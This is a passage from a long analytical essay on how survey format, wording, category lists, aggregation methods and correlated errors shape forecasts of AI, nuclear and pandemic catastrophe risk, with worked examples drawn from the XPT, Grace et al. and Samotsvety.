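Each expert first answers test questions from their own field whose answers the researchers know or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four ranges. Over many questions, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

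Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. If *s* is the share of answers that fell in each range, *p* the share that should have, and *N* the number of questions, then

*D* = 2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges

and the score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is larger than *D*. Take two experts with 20 test questions each. One has 2, 8, 8 and 2 answers in the four ranges, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, and scores about 0.62. The other has 5 in each, which means that half of the true values fell outside the limits she gave, and scores about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and he can give no weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor. In this example the second expert would have almost no influence on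 the result.

The method is hard to apply to catastrophes. The test questions should resemble the real one, but there has been no AI catastrophe to ask about. Researchers could test AI experts on how fast AI will improve, but someone who predicts that well may still misjudge whether people will lose control of it. Each field would also need its own test, and a good score on easy nuclear questions wouldn't mean the same as a good score on hard AI questions.

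The answer format is also poorly suited to unlikely catastrophes. If an expert thinks a nuclear catastrophe has a 4% chance, that whole possibility could lie above her high value for the number of deaths, where the method records nothing. Researchers could ask for more extreme values, but would then need hundreds of test questions to check them.

Even with suitable questions, the two panels might get similar weights, since the Forecasting Research Institute has found the XPT's experts and superforecasters about equally accurate so far.

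The XPT offers a substitute, because it scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers. Hadshar compares the median forecasts of each whole group with those of its top-scoring fifth. Among AI experts, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 falls from 12% to 3%, and the chance of extinction from 3% to 0.24%. Among superforecasters, the chance of extinction falls from 0.38% to 0.088%. But the top fifth of the AI experts is only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have discussed forecasts with one another a lot. Weighting people by this score may therefore only select the experts who already think like superforecasters.

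## How the question is put and how answers are combined

The same people can also give very different answers to the same question. The XPT team surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a paid online survey platform. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. The team then asked them again, this time giving about ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The graduates now had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

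| Extinction by 2100 | In percentages | In odds, with examples | Fell by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates fell by almost six orders of magnitude, but AI's share of the total changed little, from 40% to 50%. The graduates had put AI and nuclear weapons level at 2%. We can't tell whether the two stayed level, because in the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger gave the new figures for AI and for all causes together but not for nuclear weapons.

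The steady share may also mean less than it seems, because anyone who picks the lowest example probability for every danger isn't comparing the dangers. In a follow-up, the team removed the smallest probabilities from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest number that was left. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

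### Odds, examples or a second try

The drop has at least three possible causes. The team changed the answer format, added examples, and asked people a question they had already answered, which some may have taken as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

Researchers could separate the effects of format and examples by using four groups, which would answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested two simpler tests. One keeps the examples but states them in percentages, so the lightning example becomes 0.0003%. The other keeps the odds but uses only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If people still gave odds of one in millions with these examples, the odds format would be the likely cause.

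Asking for percentages may itself raise the answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. Someone who means "possible, but very unlikely" may therefore give a higher probability as a percentage than as "1 in X". Percentages below 1% also need decimals, so a person who thinks in whole numbers has no option between zero and 1%. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist, so maybe 15%.

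Odds can mislead people too. Some readers think "1 in 700" is more likely than "1 in 500" because 700 is the larger number. A survey that ranks dangers by 1-in-X answers could therefore get some people's rankings backwards.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect would still be huge. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' figures a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the median probability of extinction from AI would be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for AI experts, and the gap between the two panels would almost disappear.

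Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, the absolute size of their extinction estimates is hard to trust. The ranking is easier to trust, because the superforecasters' extinction estimate for AI would stay above the one for nuclear weapons unless the new format reduced the AI estimate by a factor about five times as large.

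### Practising on lightning and bee stings

Nobody can check whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth for AI, but researchers can test the formats on rare events with known frequencies. Karger tried this on Rodriguez during their interview. He asked for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. So examples can raise estimates as well as lower them.

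A single guess is weak evidence. The forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov is leading a large experiment of this kind with the institute. When Karger described it, the team had forecasts from a few hundred people, and some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but he didn't know whether that result would hold up.

Extinction is still harder to forecast than bee stings, because insurers could look up last year's stings and nobody has such a record for AI. Karger suggests working up to the hard questions in steps, such as asking how likely lightning will be to kill a random person in 50 years' time. The past rate is still useful there, but less so, because technology will change.

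Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes other tests that the institute was considering. Forecasters could make judgements about simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probabilities. They could also say whether a danger is more or less likely than a known risk such as lightning, without giving a number. The second idea seems promising for comparing catastrophes, since judging two dangers against the same set of known risks would put them in order even if nobody could defend a percentage for either. It wouldn't help with a forecaster who considers every catastrophe less likely than the least likely risk in the set.

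Morris explains that people often ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a similar split between what people say and what they do. Right after a suicide bombing, people thought another was less likely than before, yet they behaved more cautiously. A foundation's survey answers and its spending could therefore give different rankings of the risks, even if its staff tried to be consistent.

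Readers who commented on Morris's post suggested some simple checks. A survey could ask for the order of magnitude first and then for a more exact figure. It could show people what their answers imply, for instance that they expect 80% of the extinction risk from pathogens to come from natural ones, and let them revise. It could also ask about more death tolls. The XPT asked about none between 10% of humanity and extinction, which by its definition means that about 99.99994% of people die. One reader suspected that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% to 99.99%. A disaster that kills 99% leaves about 80 million people alive, so its probability could be very different from that of extinction, and the gap may not be the same for a nuclear war as for a hostile AI.

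### One question in three wordings

Smaller changes in wording affect answers too, even those of specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers that used three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Each researcher saw only one version.

| The question asked about the chance of this outcome from | Answers | Median | Mean |
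| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. The medians were the same in the 2022 round of the survey, which had about 150 respondents per question.

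The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion, because people like to answer 5% or 10% and a modest shift can move the median from one to the other. The means differ by only about 3 percentage points, though that is still more than would easily arise by chance with samples of this size. The 100-year limit made even less difference, perhaps because the researchers expected any disaster to come within a century or because they paid little attention to the deadline.

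None of these differences is close to a factor of 600,000. Grace and colleagues mention the XPT team's result and concede that something similar could affect their own participants to some degree. But the researchers who had thought most about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which suggests that seeing a list of rare events wouldn't make their estimates fall sharply.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about fully automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions aren't identical, but it is hard to see why the answers should be 69 years apart. A survey about AI catastrophe by 2100 could therefore get different answers depending on which milestone it mentioned first.

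### Naming a cause makes it seem likelier

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar mistake in 1983. They asked some people for the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people within the year, and the average answer was 2.2%. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. The earthquake makes the disaster easier to imagine, and "inability to control" may do the same for AI.

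Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such errors, called support theory, in 1994. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems at that moment. The judged probability that *A* is true, when the alternative is *B*, is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

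Now break *A* into two causes, *A*₁ and *A*₂, that cannot both apply. The theory says that

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

so naming the causes can raise the total but not lower it. People may have forgotten one of the causes, or may take it more seriously once they see it written down.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated how Americans die. On average, they attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes. When the researchers asked about the causes separately, the answers were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. The estimate for unnatural deaths was 32%, but the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

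More than nine in ten deaths were natural. Splitting the category improved the estimate for natural deaths but worsened the one for unnatural deaths. So a longer list of causes doesn't automatically make estimates more accurate, and a fair comparison between dangers would need about the same amount of detail for each.

The XPT asked about engineered and natural pathogens separately but had one question each for AI and nuclear weapons, so support theory suggests that its pathogen total is too high compared with the other two. If splitting the question raised that total by the same proportion as it raised the students' estimate for natural deaths, the superforecasters' median for a pathogen catastrophe would have been about 1.4% with a single question, instead of 1.8%. The superforecasters already ranked pathogens last, so removing the bias would not change the order, but it could in a survey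 where pandemics narrowly came first.

### Drifting towards equal shares

Many surveys ask people to divide 100% among a list of options. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people start by giving each option an equal share and then don't adjust far enough. The probability each option gets therefore depends on how many options are listed, an effect they called partition dependence. In five studies, they found it for both separate events and ranges of numbers. People who knew more about a subject showed less of it, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some.

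They connected this with an older experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be to blame. The full version listed six kinds of fault, such as a flat battery, plus "all other problems", which people blamed for 7.8% of failures. The researchers then left out three of the six. Those three and "all other problems" had together received 46.8%, so "all other problems" should now have received about that much, but people gave it 14%.

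A table of catastrophes is a similar list. Suppose a survey asks which danger would be to blame if a catastrophe happened by 2100, and a forecaster's real views match the superforecasters' medians. If AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens were the only options, the shares would be about 27%, 50% and 23%. Suppose also that she drifts a fifth of the way towards equal shares. With *n* options, she reports

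0.8 × her real share + 0.2 / *n*

for each of them. The table shows what happens when the survey splits pandemics in two.

| | Real share | Reported, pandemics as one option | Reported, pandemics as two options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| AI | 27% | 28% | 26% |
| Pandemics, in total | 23% | 25% | 28% |

Dividing pandemics into separate categories on a survey can lead a forecaster to rate them as more likely than an AI catastrophe, even though she has learned nothing new. The survey designer could reverse this ranking by splitting AI into accidents and misuse. The categories have more influence on people who know less about a subject, so the problem is likely to be worse for AI than for dangers with a long record.

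Partition dependence may explain some of the high figures in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, where the highest average was 21.5%. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so equal shares would put 20% on the catastrophic level. An expert who thought a catastrophe impossible, but moved a quarter of the way towards equal shares, would report 5%.

The answer ranges in the survey by Kestin and Soares raise the same suspicion. The survey offered seven, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", with 40–60% in the middle. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the middle range and the average was 50.5%, about what random choices would have produced. The audience wasn't choosing at random, since most people who changed their answers after the talk moved up, and their worry could well be real. But given these ranges, someone who typed 5% in the 2023 survey would have seen five of the seven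 above their answer, and may have wondered whether 5% was too low.

Grace and colleagues provide some evidence against giving this too much weight. They also asked researchers to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact from human-level AI, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Researchers gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction. That is well below both an equal share of 20% and the 16.2% in the open question. Researchers may have given bad outcomes less because they also had to assign probability to good ones.

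Asking for several probabilities side by side can distort the answers even when they don't have to add up to 100%. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that medical experts who marked several probabilities on one line seemed to space the marks to look neat. A forecaster giving probabilities for several catastrophes on one page might do the same.

### Picking one danger from a list

Surveys can avoid probabilities by asking people to choose from a list of causes. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and only 4% picked AI. The college graduates in the XPT team's survey had given each a probability of 2%.

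These results don't have to conflict. If a thousand people all thought nuclear war had a 2.1% chance of ending humanity and AI a 2% chance, every one of them would pick nuclear war as the more likely cause. Their choices would show which risk they think is more likely but not by how much, so a tiny difference in probability can produce a large majority.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey that asked people, without giving them a list, to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. AI or something like it, such as robots, appeared in 24% of responses. The group uses this format to measure awareness because it avoids suggesting answers. It is less suitable for measuring how likely people think extinction from AI is, because a person who forgets to mention AI might still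 give it a 5% probability if asked.

### Five forecasters and three rankings

Even with perfect questions, somebody has to turn many answers into one number. Take five imaginary forecasters who give these chances of catastrophe:

- AI: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%
- nuclear war: 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%

| Method | AI | Nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1% | 4% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 3.7% |

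Nuclear war leads by the median and by the geometric mean of odds, but AI leads easily by the mean.

The mean is the right choice for a funder who believes that one of the five forecasters is correct and gives each a one in five chance of being that person. It also makes sense for estimating expected deaths, because a real chance of 60% would matter enormously even if only one person saw it. But 12 of the 13.3 percentage points in the AI mean come from one forecaster. If that person had said 13% instead of 60%, AI would have dropped just below nuclear war. Anyone who uses the mean has to accept that one answer can change the ranking, and assume that the 60% isn't a misunderstanding or a joke.

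The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The most worried forecaster could say 6% or 99% and the AI median would still be 1%. This protects the result from careless answers, and it makes sense if an extreme number reflects the forecaster more than the danger. But if the forecaster who said 60% knows something the others don't, that information is lost when the answers are reduced to a median.

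The geometric mean of odds needs a little more arithmetic. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 60% becomes 1.5 and 0.1% becomes about 0.001. With five forecasters, we multiply their odds together and take the fifth root:

*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × *o*₃ × *o*₄ × *o*₅)^(1/5)

The combined probability is then *o*/(1 + *o*). For AI, *o* is about 0.021, which gives 2.0%.

This method treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as important as the step from 1% to 10%. One advantage is that it handles new information consistently. If all five learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too. When probabilities are averaged instead, the result depends on whether the updating happens before or after the averaging.

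However, it is very sensitive to low answers. If the least worried forecaster said 1 in a billion instead of 0.1%, the combined AI figure would fall from 2.0% to about 0.13%, while the median would stay the same and the mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the combined figure zero, whatever the other four answered. Some XPT superforecasters did answer zero, so an analyst would have to drop those answers or replace them with a small number, and the result would depend on the number chosen.

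Some researchers push the combined forecast away from 50%, because several people with separate evidence pointing the same way should together be more confident than any of them alone. One simple method, doubling the logarithm of the odds, would lower the AI forecast from 2.0% to about 0.04% and the nuclear war forecast from 3.7% to about 0.15%. Nuclear war would go from not quite twice as likely as an AI catastrophe to more than three times as likely. This adjustment seems hard to justify for catastrophes, because the forecasters mostly rely on the same few facts and 50% isn't a natural starting point.

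The reversal in this example happens because the forecasters disagree much more about AI than about nuclear war, as they did in the XPT. Among all participants' non-zero answers, the top 5% put extinction from AI at 37% or more. Those answers alone would add at least 1.85 percentage points to a mean, nearly five times the superforecasters' median. The equivalent cutoff for nuclear weapons was 4%, which would add at least 0.2 points. The XPT's published tables use medians, and means would probably put AI much further ahead.

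When forecasters agree, it hardly matters how their answers are combined. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the most general of Grace and colleagues' three questions. Their median was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the models' estimate is higher than the researchers' if we compare medians and lower if we compare means. The models' agreement isn't strong evidence that 10% is right, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written.

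Counting how many people rate each danger as more likely would also help. In the example, three of the five give AI 1% or less and nobody gives nuclear war less than 2%, so at least three think nuclear war is more likely. A reader who knew that, and that one person gave AI 60%, would understand the disagreement far better than from any of the three averages.

### Why the parts don't add up to the total

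The choice of the median also explains some of the odd arithmetic in the XPT. These are the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Median |
| --- | --- |
| AI | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | about 0.004% |
| Sum of the above | about 0.47% |
| Stated total | 1% |

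Support theory predicts the opposite, since naming the causes should have made them add up to more than the total.

As with the two kinds of pathogen, the medians for separate dangers may not add up to the median for the total risk. In an extreme case, five forecasters each give 1% to a different danger and zero to the other four. The median for every danger is zero, although every forecaster's total is 1%. Means do add up, and in this example each danger has a mean of 0.2%, so the five means sum to 1%.

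Something like this probably happened with extinction, where a few people were far more worried than the rest. For catastrophe, the superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons and the two kinds of pathogen add up to 7.93%, or 88% of their stated total of 9.05%. For extinction, the medians for the listed causes add up to only 47% of the stated total. Rounding may have contributed, since someone who carefully typed 0.38% for AI may still write 1% for everything together because it is the smallest round percentage. Some of the gap may also come from dangers that had no question of their own.

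The gap affects estimates of how much of the danger comes from AI. The superforecasters' AI figure is 38% of their stated total extinction risk, but 81% of the sum of the listed causes. A funder could use these two percentages, which come from the same forecasters in the same tournament, to justify quite different budgets.

Analysts could narrow down the cause of the gap by adding up each forecaster's answers and comparing the sum with that person's total. If the two match for most forecasters, the gap comes from using medians. If they don't, either the forecasters had other dangers in mind or they were inconsistent, and analysts could survey them to find out which. Fewer people answered the XPT's pathogen questions, which makes the comparison harder.

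## Shared assumptions and overlapping causes

People who gave a high estimate for one danger in the XPT tended to give high estimates for the others. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, points out the same pattern for natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, where it is harder to explain. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100, compared with 0.01% among the least worried third.

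Clancy takes this as a sign of temperament, since AI does not cause volcanic eruptions. He suspects that pessimistic people are more likely to become experts, but sees no reason why overly optimistic people would do well in forecasting tournaments. Partly for this reason, he thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the specialists.

But the two groups may also have had a real disagreement about how deadly a supereruption would be. By RAND's figures, the chance of a supereruption between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.5%. If we ignore other natural dangers, someone should answer 0.14% if they think just over a quarter of supereruptions would kill a tenth of humanity, and 0.01% if they think about one in fifty would. Someone who expects governments to cope badly with years of failed harvests has some reason to expect them to cope badly with a pandemic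 or a dangerous AI too.

A view like this, whether it comes from temperament or an argument, pushes all of a person's estimates in the same direction. If the view is wrong, the estimates are wrong too, but the ranking of the risks may still be right.

### How a shared error can help

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered someone comparing two samples of handwriting. A judge in a generous mood rates both samples a little too high, which does not distort the comparison. Thurstone's formula for such comparisons, which he also gives in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, applies to comparing catastrophes too.

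Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of σ₁ for AI and σ₂ for nuclear weapons. Let *r* be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The error in the gap between the two estimates has a variance, or squared standard deviation, of

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*r*σ₁σ₂

The last term is there because subtracting one estimate from the other removes whatever error they share.

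Errors can be measured in orders of magnitude, so that an estimate ten times too high is off by 1. Suppose the errors in both estimates follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one danger is ten times as likely as the other. If the errors are unrelated, the gap between the estimates has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The person gets the order wrong when the errors move that gap by more than 1, or 0.71 standard deviations, in the wrong direction. This happens about 24% of the time.

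With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 and the standard deviation to 0.63, although each estimate is as inaccurate as before. The errors now have to move the gap by 1.58 standard deviations, which happens about 6% of the time.

The order of two risks is harder to get right when the gap between them is smaller. The first two rows of this table use the gaps between the superforecasters' medians for AI and nuclear weapons, and the other columns show how often one person would get the order wrong.

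| True gap | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 times (as for catastrophe) | 42% | 39% | 33% |
| 5.1 times (as for extinction) | 31% | 24% | 13% |
| 10 times | 24% | 16% | 6% |

Tossing a coin would give the wrong order half the time. If people's errors are this large, one person's opinion is weak evidence of whether AI or nuclear weapons are more likely to cause a catastrophe, even when most of the error cancels.

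We don't know the correlation between forecasts of different catastrophes, but Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 separate worries about AI and found an average correlation of 0.48 between them. With that correlation, a person would rank two risks that differ tenfold in the wrong order about 16% of the time. But the answers were levels of concern, not probabilities, and worries about AI and nuclear war could be less correlated than worries about AI alone.

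### When the errors don't cancel

A shared assumption helps comparison less if it affects one estimate more than another. Someone who is too optimistic about remote communities surviving a disaster could greatly underestimate the risk of extinction from nuclear war but only slightly underestimate the risk from AI, which might not spare those communities.

Assume that one risk is ten times as likely as the other, and that errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude for AI and 0.5 for nuclear weapons. Under the formula, a person ranks the two risks in the wrong order 26% of the time if the errors are unrelated, 19% if their correlation is 0.8, and still 16% if they always rise and fall together. Estimates for AI are probably less certain than those for nuclear war, so we shouldn't expect correlated errors to improve the ranking as much as they would if both estimates were equally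 uncertain.

Errors can also push two estimates apart. Thurstone noted that an unusually fine sample of handwriting can make the one beside it look worse. Similarly, someone who has argued for years that AI is the danger that matters might give nuclear war too low a probability. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.5, the chance of getting a tenfold gap wrong rises to 28%.

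The errors cancel only if the same person estimates both dangers. When an AI researcher supplies the AI figure and an arms control specialist supplies the nuclear one, the researcher's pessimism affects only the AI figure. If their errors are unrelated, the chance of ranking the two dangers in the wrong order returns to 24%. The XPT's expert columns therefore don't benefit from this cancellation, and the true chance could be higher than 24% if one profession is more inclined to worry than the other.

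### Eighty people who count as three

Asking more people reduces the error, but by less if they all make the same mistakes. Let *n* people estimate the same danger, each with an error variance of σ², and let *r* now be the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of their estimates has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* people with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

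*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

So *n* people who share some of their errors are only as good as *m* people whose errors are independent. If the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.3, eighty people count as 80/24.7, or about 3.2. Asking more people can't raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 3.3.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. A follow-up article, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), calls their result "surprising" in its subtitle. Ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones, according to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. This fits the formula, which gives 2.7 for ten people at a correlation of 0.3.

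The table applies the formula to groups about the size of the XPT's biorisk experts, AI experts and superforecasters.

| Number of people | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

If the correlation between panel members' errors is 0.3 or above, the size of the panel hardly matters, because adding members doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. Seven biorisk experts would be nearly as informative as eighty superforecasters if the members of both panels were equally accurate and their errors equally correlated.

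The higher correlations in the table are realistic for some panels. *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) examined panels that had answered test questions with known answers. For each question, it recorded whether each expert's best guess was above or below the true value, then calculated how often experts erred on the same side. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts in a joint European and American study of dispersion, and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting Dutch office rents.

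In the dispersion study, all eight experts erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on fewer than one question. But many other panels showed less dependence. Kallen and Cooke could rule out independence in only about half of them, which they thought was fewer than many people would expect. Panels with more test questions were more likely to show dependence, so some of the others may have had too few questions to reveal it.

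This method requires knowing the true answers, so it can't be used on forecasts of extinction. Several things could have led the XPT's participants to make similar errors, including the earlier estimates on their question sheets and months of discussion in teams. So 0.3 seems reasonable for them, but it is only a guess.

The statistics published with the XPT don't reveal such errors either. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the 95% intervals for total extinction risk were narrow, with the top of the superforecasters' interval only twice the bottom. Another commenter explained that the intervals show the median forecast among people of that kind and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. If all superforecasters made the same tenfold mistake, the interval would be in the wrong place but just as narrow.

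Suppose again that each person's error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The geometric mean of eighty people's estimates would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3 if their errors were independent, and by a factor of about 3.6 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3 with each other.

Shared errors make a large difference to a close ranking. Suppose nuclear weapons are 1.9 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Two separate panels of eighty people would get the order wrong about 4% of the time if every member's errors were independent, but 36% of the time if errors within each panel had a correlation of 0.3. With that same correlation among its members, a single panel estimating both dangers would get the order wrong about 22% of the time if its errors for AI and nuclear weapons had a correlation of 0.8.

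Panels of AI models may also have correlated errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts are the medians of four models, and when the project started, two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, but all four probably learned from much of the same text. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the four would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

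### One disaster in two rows

Some disasters fit more than one category. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, or a faulty AI system might falsely report a missile attack and set off a nuclear war. Anyone tabulating the risks has to decide where to count such events.

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, counts catastrophes with several causes under every category they fit. In October 2024, seven of its members estimated the chance that various disasters would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Under their rule, if somebody used a biological weapon invented by AI during a third world war, the attack would count under AI, biological weapons and World War III.

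| Calamity | Combined estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War of any kind | 23% | 18–40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15–30% |
| World War III | 12% | 5–40% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Biological or chemical accident | 2.4% | 0.8–10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2–2% |

The rest of their list includes a civil war in the United States (0.92%), a solar storm (0.2%) and an asteroid impact (0.02%). The forecasters gave no separate figure for nuclear war, which they named as something they might have covered with more energy. The table therefore can't tell us whether they considered AI or nuclear weapons more dangerous. (In the notes below the table, war is at 25% and World War III at 15%. The lower figures seem to include one extra forecast each, of 18% and 5%.)

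The estimates add up to about 98%, but the chance of at least one calamity is lower. The estimate for war already includes World War III. If we leave World War III out and treat the other calamities as independent, that chance is about 61%. Overlaps between AI and war would lower it further.

Even with a stated rule, the forecasters weren't sure how to apply it. One wondered whether wars caused by AI counted as AI. Another assumed that they did, and gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

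0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

That was the highest of six answers. If this forecaster had left out wars and said 10%, the combined AI estimate would have dropped from 9.7% to 7.4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a narrower rule. In LEAP, it asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and it asks AI models about those in which AI is the "proximate cause", or roughly the most immediate one. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". The median answer from 368 forecasters was 35%. The Metaculus wording might exclude a catastrophe caused by an AI weapon that works as its owner intended, which both of the institute's wordings could include.

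The choice of rule can change an estimate a lot. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum post, gives a 9.1% chance of a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI and a 16.9% chance of one that involves advanced AI in some other way. The same forecast could therefore put either 9.1% or 26% in the AI row.

We could also ask how much less likely a disaster would be without AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats AI this way, as a risk factor that can make other disasters more likely. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not directly end humanity but could lead countries to build or use worse weapons.

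In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. On those figures, four in five such epidemics in a world with these AI abilities wouldn't happen without them, even though a person might release the pathogen every time. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is far higher than 100,000 deaths, so the proportion could be different for a catastrophe.

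### How the rule can reverse the order

Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe could happen in five separate ways by 2100, with these invented probabilities:

- AI acts on its own: 2%
- nuclear war without any role for AI: 2.5%
- nuclear war that AI sets off: 1.5%
- pandemic without any role for AI: 1.5%
- pandemic from a pathogen that someone designs with AI: 1%

Suppose also that the last kind of pandemic and the war that AI sets off would not happen without AI.

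| | Every row that fits | Direct cause only | To AI if it wouldn't happen without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 4.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Pandemics | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Sum of the rows | 11% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

AI ranks first under two of the rules and last under the third, although the forecaster's beliefs are the same in each case. Only the last two columns add up to her total of 8.5%.

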